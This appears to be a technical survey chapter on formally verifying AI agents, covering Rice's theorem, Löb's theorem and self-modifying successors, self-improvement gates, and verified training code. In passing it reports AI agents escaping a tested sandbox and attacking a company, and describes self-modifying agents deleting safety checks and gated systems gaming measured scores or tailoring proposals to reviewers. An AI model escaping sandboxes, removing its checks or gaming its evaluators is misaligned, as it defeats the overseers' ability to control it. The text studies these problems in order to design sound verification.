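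*Interaction Trees* (Xia, Zakowski and colleagues, 2019) develops a tree structure for representing programs that communicate with an environment. Each node returns a result, takes a silent step, or performs a visible event such as reading a sensor. After an event, the tree has one branch for each answer the environment could give. A safety property can then require that no path through the tree contains a forbidden motor command. The usual notion of equivalence ignores any finite run of silent steps, so a programmer can swap a slow calculation for a fast one without changing the visible behaviour (*Choice Trees*, 2022). The original trees cover only first-order programs, which do not pass functions to one another as data. *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees* (2023) removes that restriction.

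Even a planner that always finishes may take too long for a moving vehicle. The usual remedy is to add a step counter and a fallback, such as braking if the planner has found nothing after 10,000 steps. The program then has a provable limit on its running time, even if nobody can predict how long the search would take without the cutoff.

### Rice's theorem

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Rice's theorem extends this to other questions about behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies it to AI safety. In plain words, the theorem is:

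> Let P be a set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all such functions. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether the function that x computes belongs to P.

A *partial computable function* is a function computed by a program that may never answer on some inputs. To prove the theorem, suppose an algorithm can decide whether any given program's function is in P. Assume that the function that never answers is outside P (if it is inside, use the complement of P instead), and choose a program g whose function is in P. For any program M, write a new program that runs M and, if M halts, behaves like g. The new program's function is in P exactly when M halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

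The theorem applies only to algorithms that give a correct yes or no for *every* program. It does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", or a proof about one program. It also covers only properties of the function a program computes, not properties of its text. A type checker examining `control` decides whether the text contains a valid proof of the speed limit, so it rejects a clamp that computes the same speeds but leaves out the proof.

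Safety often depends on what a program does while it runs as well as on its final output. Kang and Kim (2026) therefore prove separately, in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, that no algorithm can always tell whether a program is unsafe, provided that at least one program is unsafe and that running a simulation beforehand neither causes nor prevents the violation. A language designer can make the first condition false. If the only motor command in a language accepts a `SafeSpeed`, then no program can break the speed limit, and an algorithm can correctly answer "safe" every time.

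Gumbau Mezquita draws a much broader conclusion, that any system expressive enough to be a general intelligence is beyond algorithmic certification. This is wrong for individual systems. A program that can simulate any other program, and passes every resulting speed through `control`, can compute anything that a computer can, and its type still guarantees the limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system may be verifiable at one moment, and bases much of the argument on systems that rewrite themselves. The example does not settle that case, because such a system might remove `control`.

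In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) take Rice's theorem as a reason to build safety in from the start. This is a sound reading of the theorem. A designer can construct infinitely many systems with a desired property from a finite set of components proven to have it and operations that preserve it. They also want every AI system to halt, so that its properties become decidable. But halting alone does not make checking practical, since a system with L-bit inputs has 2^L cases, as they acknowledge. A proof also doesn't require halting, since `driver` never halts and provably stays within its speed limit.

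### Safe programs that have no proof

Some individual programs are safe although no proof of their safety exists in a given theory. Let T be the theory in which the designers write their proofs, and consider this program:

```
search(n) =
    if n encodes a proof of 1 = 0 in T   then command speed 1000
    else                                 wait, then search(n + 1)
```

One can encode any text as a number and check in finite time whether the text is a valid proof. Starting from 0, the program checks whether each number in turn encodes the proof it is searching for. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, so the program waits forever and is safe.

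Suppose T could prove the program safe. T can prove that if the program is safe, then no number encodes a proof of 1 = 0, so T would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot do this. So if T is consistent, the program is safe but T cannot prove it. A stronger theory, such as T with the added axiom "T is consistent", can prove it, but there is another safe program that the stronger theory cannot prove safe.

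*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a version for any checker that never approves an unsafe program. The new program searches for a certificate that would make the checker approve it, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and misbehave, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is also only slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 950 characters longer than its checker.

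A less contrived program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehaves if it finds one. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. The conjecture holds for every number checked so far, up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so no feasible test would reveal a fault.

Such cases seem to be rare among programs not designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small machine language, and methods that never give a wrong verdict determined whether the program was safe or unsafe for 98.2% of them. But programs this small are weak evidence about real agents.

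A better reason for not worrying is that a designer can usually avoid the unprovable program without giving up its behaviour. `search` does nothing but wait, and a program that simply waits has a trivial proof. More generally, suppose a program can check each action against the safety property before taking it:

```
guarded(observation) =
    let action = original(observation)
    if allowed(action) then action
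    else                    stop
```

If `original` is safe, the test always succeeds, so `guarded` takes the same actions slightly later. Even if `original` has no safety proof, `guarded` has a short one, because it takes only actions that pass the test. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter, which replaces any output that a judging function rejects. For safety properties of this kind, incompleteness rules out some ways of writing an agent but doesn't rule out any safe behaviour.

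The method works only if the test finishes, stopping is itself safe, and the delay does not matter. For the robot on the loading dock, `allowed` would have to exclude moves that lead to dead ends, which requires a world model. The method also fails for a liveness requirement such as "answer every request eventually", because there is no moment of violation for a filter to catch. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can confirm every program that meets this requirement, and that none can confirm every program that violates it.

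### The appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be very sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Dickson criticised, among others, a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro replied in the comments that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system really has must have a formal proof.

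The `search` program is a counterexample. Gödel's completeness theorem applies to *first-order* theories, in which "for every" ranges over individual objects and not over sets of them. Such a theory proves every statement that is true in all its *models*, which are the structures that satisfy its axioms. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are one model of the axioms of arithmetic, but there are also *non-standard* models, which contain additional elements larger than all the ordinary numbers.

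Let T be Peano arithmetic, a standard first-order theory of the whole numbers. Since T cannot prove that `search` is safe, the completeness theorem implies that T has a model in which `search` commands a speed of 1000 at a step whose number is one of the additional elements. No real machine ever reaches such a step, so the program is safe in practice even though it is unsafe in this non-standard model. Omohundro's argument treats a property that holds for the actual system as if it held in every model. Second-order axioms, which can also refer to sets, rule out the non-standard models, but as Gumbau Mezquita explains, second-order logic has no complete proof system.

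Omohundro could make the weaker claim that every safe machine with finite memory can be proved safe. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it is safe, a list of all the states it can reach amounts to a proof. But just 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof that anyone could write down has to rest instead on some reason why the machine is safe.

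Omohundro's more practical argument is that complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident, and that a programmer who is justifiably confident in a piece of software has some argument for its correctness in mind. Omohundro estimates that a formal version of that argument would be 4 to 10 times longer than the informal one. The practical argument doesn't depend on the completeness theorem and is much more convincing, although a programmer's confidence may also come from testing or from unstated assumptions about the software's surroundings. Omohundro suggests adding such assumptions as axioms, as cryptographers do when they assume that certain functions are hard to invert, and warns that a false axiom can undo the guarantees that depend on it.

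### Universal and existential statements

Kang and Kim explain the asymmetry between attack and defence by the logical form of what each side wants to establish:

- Program P is safe: for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps causes no violation.
- Statement S is provable: there is a p such that p is a proof of S.

Logicians call the first form Π₁ and the second Σ₁. One counterexample refutes a universal statement like the first, but no finite number of successful tests proves it. A single example is enough to prove an existential statement, such as the second form or an attacker's claim that some input breaks the program.

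Kang and Kim prove that better AI does not remove this asymmetry. Suppose an AI system proposes attacks on a program, and a rule determines when it gives up. However good its proposals are, it gives up on infinitely many unsafe programs without finding an attack. If there were only finitely many, one could list them in a table, use it to correct the system's answers, and have an algorithm that identifies all unsafe programs, which is impossible. Their example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that had passed its tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

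The result favours designing agents to be provable over relying on tests. The safety of P is a universal statement, but a proof of it is finite, so an AI system can search for one. Wrong guesses do no harm because the kernel rejects them. The proof typically uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. A simple invariant for `driver` is that every speed so far has been between −5 and 5.

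Kang and Kim also show that if T is consistent and proves that P is safe, then P is safe in the mathematical model. If P were unsafe, some input would cause a violation after a finite number of steps. T could prove this by calculation, which would contradict its theorem that P is safe. T cannot prove its own consistency, but all proofs in T share that one assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for a long time.

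### The Kolmogorov-complexity argument

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, lets x stand for a record of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and lets P(x) mean that the output complies. The main theorem is that, for every sufficiently large n, a sound theory T cannot prove any statement of the form

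P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search the proofs in T until it found such a statement for a given n, and print the x in that statement. The program needs a fixed amount of text plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n this total is less than n bits, so K(x) would be less than n, which contradicts the statement T proved.

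The proof is correct, but it does not depend on P. Replacing P(x) with "1 = 1" gives the same conclusion, which Gregory Chaitin had already established in 1974. Hasan is wrong to infer from the proof that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), not that x is complex.

A simple policy is a counterexample to Hasan's inference. Suppose a record complies if its first bit is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of them have very high complexity. A verifier can still certify all of them by reading one bit. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but if a fixed verifier can check those proofs, it is certifying cases that Hasan infers cannot be certified. The argument therefore does not affect an agent designed to be provable.

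### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, claim that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

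In the simplest version of their proof, an AI system A judges whether programs always finish, and A itself always gives some answer. They then write a program that consults A:

```
puzzle() =
    if A(puzzle) = "always finishes"   then loop forever
    else                               return 0
```

If A answered "always finishes", `puzzle` would loop and the answer would be false. If A is safe, it therefore never gives that answer, so `puzzle` returns 0 and finishes. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that `puzzle` finishes, but A can never give that answer itself. By the paper's definition, A is not a general intelligence.

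The later version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms are better because the theorem concerns whether a system's claims are true, not whether its actions cause harm. This version also covers programs that might enter harmful states, and systems that give probabilities. Even if A's probabilities are allowed to be off by 0.25, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

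The human succeeds only by assuming that A is accurate. A second AI system could make the same assumption about A and solve `puzzle` too, although it would then have a puzzle of its own that it could not solve. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this, and also that their results concern the worst case. Their definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that people would fail a version of it, because a program could consult a reliable mathematician and then do the opposite of what the mathematician said.

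`driver` does not judge other programs, so the theorem does not rule out a proof that it obeys its speed limit. A more capable agent could answer "don't know" when it met a program like `puzzle`, which would make it slightly less general but no less safe. Abstaining is a bigger drawback when an agent's job is to judge programs that reason about the agent itself, as it may have to do before it hands control to a successor.

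## Agents that must approve their own replacements

An agent that can rewrite its own program needs a rule for choosing its *successor*, the program that replaces it. Without one, an agent with a provable speed limit could replace itself with a program that has no `control` function. The obvious rule is to install a successor only if there is a proof that it is safe. This works for successors that act by simple calculation, but a theorem of logic limits the rule when the successor also decides what to do by searching for proofs.

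### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the expected total of future rewards. It writes candidate programs, each called *switchprog*, and tries to prove a *target theorem* about one of them:

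> u(state at time t, with the switch bit set to 1) > u(state at time t, with the switch bit set to 0).

A bit value of 1 means handing control to switchprog, and 0 means continuing with the present software, which includes searching for other rewrites. When the proof searcher has proved a target theorem, a routine checks that there is still time before t, sets the bit to 1, waits until t has passed and runs switchprog. The initial software can start switchprog only through this routine, but once running, switchprog may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the routine itself.

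The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the searcher might find later. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite, and Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. Consistency is not quite enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements, for instance from a wrong axiom about the environment.

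Some target theorems may be easy to prove. For example, the machine does not have to calculate either utility if it can show that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes. But the search is very slow in general. It runs many proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. A proof that this program would write in one second could take the search about 10²⁰ seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

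The target theorem concerns utility, so a rewrite that deletes a safety check passes if it raises u. A designer who cares about a safety property can require a proof of that property instead. In either case, the successor may later replace itself too. As Schmidhuber points out, a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later self-modifications. This makes the proof harder to find, because the machine has to reason about what its successor will do when the successor acts on its own proofs.

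### Löb's theorem

Let T be the theory in which the agent writes its proofs, and let □X mean "T proves X". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

> if T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

T can prove "if X is provable in T, then X is true" only when T proves X.

This is surprising, because anyone who relies on T believes □X → X for every X. But suppose X is 1000 ≤ 5. T can prove that X is false, so □X → X means that T does not prove X, and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit to every statement that T does not prove.

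The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, give the example "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Let L be such a sentence with X in place of Santa Claus, so that T proves L ↔ (□L → X). Suppose that T proves □X → X. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → X), because L implies □L → X.
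2. □L → (□□L → □X), from line 1, because proofs of "A implies B" and of A combine into a proof of B.
3. □L → □□L, because T can check a proof of L and so prove that one exists.
4. □L → □X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → X, from line 4 and the assumption that T proves □X → X.
6. L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. X, from lines 5 and 7.

### The Löbian obstacle

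Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, used the theorem to study *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Suppose agent A takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of the statement Safe(b). Its proposed successor B follows the same rule but searches faster. Installing B is itself an action, so A needs a proof in T that it is safe. A can reason as follows:

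1. If B takes action b, then B has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. This follows from B's source code.
2. So if B takes action b, then □Safe(b).
3. Installing B is safe if, for every b, Safe(b) holds whenever B takes action b.
4. To get from line 2 to the condition in line 3, A needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for a particular b only if T proves Safe(b).

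A can therefore rely on B's proofs only for actions that T already proves safe. If b is an unsafe action, such as driving off a loading dock, a sound theory has no proof of Safe(b), so it cannot prove line 4 for b. The argument needs line 4 for every action, so A cannot use it to approve B, even though B has the same standard of safety as A.

The obstacle does not affect successors that act by calculation. If B passes every speed through `control`, A can prove the speed limit from B's code without using line 4. The obstacle arises when designers want B to use methods that A did not foresee to discover that an action is safe. Much of the value of a more capable successor lies in such discoveries. Limiting the length of B's proofs helps somewhat, because A can then confirm line 4 for a given action by going through all the proofs below the limit, but this requires A to do B's search in advance.

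### Löb's theorem in a typed language

If propositions are types, then □X is the type of *syntax trees* for programs of type X, which are data structures that represent the programs' source code. A function of type □X → X takes this source code and returns a value of type X, as an interpreter does. In a total language where Löb's theorem holds, such a function can exist only if X already has a value.

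Gross and colleagues worked this out in the proof assistant Agda. They defined a miniature language whose types include functions, syntax trees, a trivially true proposition and a false one. Its only terms are the trivial proof and Löb's rule. They then wrote a total function that translates every term of the miniature language into Agda, which proves the language consistent if Agda is. Three more facts follow in a few lines:

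- No program in the language has the false type.
- No program in the language proves that fact.
- The language has no interpreter that works at every type, because an interpreter for the false type would, by Löb's rule, give that type a value.

The shortest version is twelve lines long and shows only that adding Löb's theorem to such a language creates no contradiction. A longer version derives the theorem from the assumption that types can refer to their own source code, and another assumes only an operation that turns code into quoted code. The theorem does not rule out Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreter for F-omega, because that language has no separate syntax for its own types.

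For an agent, X could be the type `Agent`, whose values provably keep to the speed limit for as long as they run. Löb's theorem permits a function from source code to `Agent`, because `Agent` already has a value, `driver`, which the function could return whatever code it receives. But no such function can faithfully run every agent written in the language, for the same reason that a total language lacks its own evaluator. The program that loads and starts successors must therefore be written outside the language or stop them after a fixed number of steps.

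### Successors with weaker theories

A theory cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, but it can prove this about a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ, for every property P, the axiom that P(b) holds whenever Tₙ proves P(b). Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such sequences long before anyone applied them to AI.

An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉, because line 4 of its argument is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. After a hundred replacements, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor. A designer can start with a larger number, but every replacement still weakens the agent's logic, even if it improves everything else.

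Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a version of this in the proof assistant HOL4 and then removed the countdown. HOL stands for higher-order logic. They work with a copy of HOL defined inside HOL itself, so that the outer logic can prove theorems about proofs in the inner one. For almost any statement φ that a user chooses, their software proves

> if inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

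The argument combines two results. Earlier work showed that anything inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model in which the inner version of φ means the same as φ does outside.

By Gödel's second theorem, this requires an extra assumption, here the existence of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists routinely study this assumption, but the standard axioms do not imply it.

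The proofs in inner HOL may not use the same assumption. With n + 1 inaccessible cardinals nested inside one another, the outer logic can trust proofs that assume n of them, so the countdown returns. *Model polymorphism* avoids it by putting the number inside the statement that each successor must satisfy. Define:

- Safe(t, v): program v, and any later versions that it permits, behave safely for t replacements.
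- Large(t): there are t nested inaccessible cardinals.

In Fallenstein and Kumar's example, v₀ is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. It installs a new version v only with a proof in HOL that

> for every t, Large(t) implies Safe(t, v).

If such a proof exists, then by their reflection theorem, Large(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. To show that v₀ is safe for t + 1 replacements, the designers first verify v₀ up to the first replacement. The version it installs must then be safe for the remaining t, which the reflection theorem guarantees if Large(t + 1) holds. This proves that Large(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀). Together with the case of no replacements, this gives exactly the statement that v₀ requires of its successors. Each successor can use the same argument, because the replacement already made offsets the extra cardinal it needs.

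The conclusion that v₀ is safe for any number of replacements still requires Large(t) for every t. This follows from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much stronger assumption that some set theorists also use. It is odd for a file's protection to depend on this assumption, but the assumption is probably a smaller risk than a mistake in the description of the hardware. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection theorems but left a working self-modifying system to future research.

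### Logics without Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem has four ingredients: the self-referential sentence, the rule for combining proofs, the step from □X to □□X, and the rule that T proves □X whenever it proves X. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for logics that lack one of them. In these logics, □X means that an agent knows or believes X.

Ahrenbach first shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once an agent can consider self-referential sentences. The usual logic of belief, for example, has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes all the axioms, so it believes "if I believe 1 = 0, then 1 = 0". By Löb's theorem, it then believes 1 = 0.

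Ahrenbach's two alternatives drop the step from □X to □□X, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Löb's theorem no longer follows, and the agent can know that everything it knows is true. This looks like the self-trust that A lacked, but self-reference still makes the axioms inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know D. This is what D states, so D is a theorem. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows D, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague described this paradox in 1960, and it does not use the step that Ahrenbach removed. The logics are consistent only if the agent cannot form sentences like D.

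An agent that acts on formal proofs could not drop that step anyway, because its theory can check proofs.

Another option is to stop requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent accepts a successor because it expects good results on average, which is much weaker than a proof that a particular bad event never happens.

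### A checker that every successor must keep

Fallenstein and Kumar also describe a simpler design that needs no tower of cardinals:

```
replace(new, proof) =
    if new contains this same replace function, unchanged,
       and check(proof, "new is safe until it calls replace")
    then run new
    else keep the current program
```

The first program is safe until its first replacement. Every later version has a proof that it is safe until the next one, and must run the same `check` function on its own successors. The designers need to establish just once that `check` accepts only valid proofs. They also assume that valid proofs in T have true conclusions, as does everyone who relies on a theorem proved in T. No agent in the chain has to prove this assumption.

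The design needs an addition if the successor is B, which takes any action it can prove safe in T. A proof in T that B is safe until the next replacement would run into the problem at line 4 again. The designers can avoid this by putting the check on actions in the code that never changes. B then submits each action with its proof, and the fixed checker decides whether to allow it. The designers' argument covers every action that passes, so nobody has to trust the way B reasons.

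This seems the best available solution for most purposes, but the agent can never improve its own logic or checker. Every successor also inherits any bug in `check`, and an agent that searches for proofs might find it. The guarantee holds only if the successor has no other way to reach the motors or the memory that holds the fixed code.

Designers can relax the ban on changing the checker without running into the obstacle again. The theorem prover Milawa lets a user replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. The new checker can therefore be faster, but it cannot prove any additional theorems. Because the proof only compares what the two checkers can prove, the old checker does not have to establish that its own theorems are true.

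*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar rule to a stack of *interpreters*, programs that run other programs. A program can change the interpreter that runs it, but only with a proof, checked by Lean, that existing programs will give the same results. The system accepted a change that makes a number in front of a list act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` now gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof existed. Programs can also change the rules for accepting changes, subject to approval one level further up the stack, but Lean's kernel stays fixed.

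A change can keep existing results the same and still be unsafe. Before the change, `(2 3 4)` was an error. If that error would have stopped a robot, turning the expression into a valid calculation could make the robot move.

### Gates that must recognise every improvement

The designs above sometimes reject a good successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that any automatic *gate*, a program that decides whether to accept an update, must either reject some good successors or accept some bad ones. The gate V takes the current agent p and a proposed agent q, and always returns yes or no. A score J, which may be uncomputable, measures how good an agent really is.

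- V is *sound* if it approves q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is *complete* if it approves q whenever J(q) > J(p).

No gate is both, even for a very simple score that is 1 if the agent returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent returns 0, and the proposal is this program:

```
candidate(input) =
    if V(current, candidate) = "yes" then return 0
    else                             return 1
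```

If the gate V approves the candidate, the candidate is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects the candidate, the candidate is an improvement, so V is not complete. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also prove that the task remains impossible when the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

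Letting the gate make random decisions does not help. If a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time, another program can simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a gate that is always right, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a human.

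| Gate | Approves only improvements? | Approves every improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | yes | no |
| Accepts everything | no | yes |
| Requires a proof of improvement | yes, if the proof system is sound | no |
| Runs every proposal with a time limit | only as measured within the limit | only as measured within the limit |

The Gödel machine requires a proof that its replacement is an improvement, and Moser and colleagues show that any such requirement excludes infinitely many real improvements. For instance, a program that returns 1 is an improvement on a program that runs forever. Proving this requires proving that the old program never stops, and no sound proof system can do that in every such case.

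This loss is usually acceptable for safety, because an agent that rejects a good successor stays as safe as it was. The exception is an agent with a known fault that the successor would fix.

Gumbau Mezquita asks instead whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next self-modification, which is represented as a computable operation that turns one program into another. The main result is that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The argument again relies on Rice's theorem, this time applied to the property of staying safe under the operation. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

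This does not follow for individual systems. Suppose successor number n responds to every request with a speed equal to the remainder when n is divided by 6. The behaviour changes with each replacement, forever, but the speed provably stays between 0 and 5. A more useful agent could replace its planner any number of times while keeping `control` and the fixed checker.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would have to be one itself and would need its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that must work out unaided whether a program is safe, but a proof checker can be far simpler than the system whose proofs it checks. The paper does count proof-carrying code among the workable forms of containment, and says that each gives up some generality, speed of verification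 or exactness.

### What existing systems use instead of proofs

Most existing self-improving AI systems accept changes without proof. According to Moser and colleagues, a typical system proposes a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new *checkpoint* (a saved set of learned parameters). A suite of tests, an automated reviewer or a *reward model* (a network trained to score results) then determines whether the change is accepted. In The AI Scientist, one language model generates research ideas and code and runs the experiments, and a second model reviews the outcome.

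These gates work with time limits and a finite number of proposals, which makes exact decisions possible. The gate can run every proposal up to the limit and pick one with a better measured score. The self-referential candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would exceed the limit. But Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of agents showing that the measured score can rise while the true score falls, even when no agent is trying to deceive the gate. With ten tasks, the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each replacement solves one more task quickly and gives up on another, and the gate approves it. After five replacements, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5.

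Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. They also recommend sandboxes, gradual deployment, restrictions on the kinds of updates a system may make, and occasional human review. A system that learns to predict its reviewer can still tailor its proposals to the reviewer's preferences instead of the designer's goal.

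These tests would be easiest to replace with proofs when the change is a code patch. A new checkpoint changes only the learned parameters, so approving it this way would require a proof about those parameters or about the training program that produced them.

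## Proving the training code correct

Proving a training program correct is appealing because one proof might cover every network the program produces. Existing proofs establish narrower facts, for instance that a program correctly implements its mathematics or that a simple learning method eventually stops. These facts don't determine how a trained network responds to a particular input.

### Certigrad

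Most training programs start with arbitrary parameters and improve them in small steps. A number called the *loss* measures how badly the network is doing, and its *gradient* is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Each step nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards through the network from the loss.

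A mistake in computing gradients can go unnoticed for years, because developers tend to blame poor results on the data or the model. Selsam and colleagues cite a bug report about Theano, a machine learning library then almost ten years old, in which the loss kept diverging partway through training. After various experiments, the Theano team agreed only that the cause was probably an error in the code. Selsam and colleagues therefore built Certigrad, a training system written in Lean with a proof that its gradients are correct.

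Certigrad works on *stochastic computation graphs*. Each node in such a graph either calculates a value from earlier nodes or draws a random number from a distribution that they determine. The final nodes hold costs, and the loss is the expected value of their sum. That expected value is often too hard to compute exactly, so the program runs the graph with particular random draws and estimates the gradient from the run. The main theorem is

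E[ bprop(g, θ, X) ] = ∇θ E[ cost(g, X) ],

where g is the graph, θ the parameter, X the values at the nodes in one run, and bprop Certigrad's backpropagation program. The left side is the average of the estimates over all possible runs, and the right side is the true gradient. An estimate with this property is *unbiased*.

For example, suppose a node draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ, or 6 when θ = 3. One unbiased estimate is z²(z − θ). It averages 6, but its variance is 222, so a single run can be far off. If we instead write z as θ + e, where e has mean 0, the cost becomes (θ + e)² and its gradient is 2(θ + e). This also averages 6, with a variance of only 4. Certigrad can rewrite graphs this way, with a proof that the expected cost stays the same. The main theorem holds for both versions,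 although the first needs about 55 times as many runs for the same precision.

### What the proof attempt exposed

Selsam and colleagues began with a placeholder that always returned 0, and used the failing proof to work out what the program had to do. Once they had proved a simple version correct, they wrote a faster one that stores intermediate results. The new code was short, but it contained two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic. They could not prove that the two versions agree until they had fixed both errors.

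The theorem also needed repairs. The first version left out the conditions that every node has a unique identifier, that every cost is a single number, and that certain nodes are differentiable whatever the random draws. Certigrad assumes standard facts about real numbers and integrals as axioms instead of constructing them from first principles. To save work, the researchers deliberately began with axioms that ignored whether integrals exist. Leaving out such conditions is risky, since the axiom "x/x = 1 for every x", with no exception for 0, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Making the axioms sound required no change to the code, but the theorem then also had to assume that the integrals exist and that the gradient can be moved inside them.

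Users have to show that their own graphs meet all these conditions. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that proves this automatically for many models.

The proof is about real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. *Great expectations* (Saul, 2025) develops an Agda library in which "this estimator is unbiased" can be a type. The library's number type must obey the usual laws of arithmetic, so floating-point numbers don't qualify unless the programmer falsely postulates that they do. Certigrad is proved correct with real numbers but runs on floating-point ones, and it uses Eigen, an unverified C++ library, for its matrix operations. Selsam and colleagues concede that the switch to floating point technically invalidates the theorem, but they regard rounding as a separate, well-understood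 kind of error.

To test the system, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on images of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. Much of the speed comes from Eigen, since most of the training time goes to multiplying matrices. *TorchLean*, a successor to this work, includes verified differentiation for the graph programs it supports.

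Correct gradients do not guarantee that training ends with a good network, or that it ends at all.

### Training that provably stops

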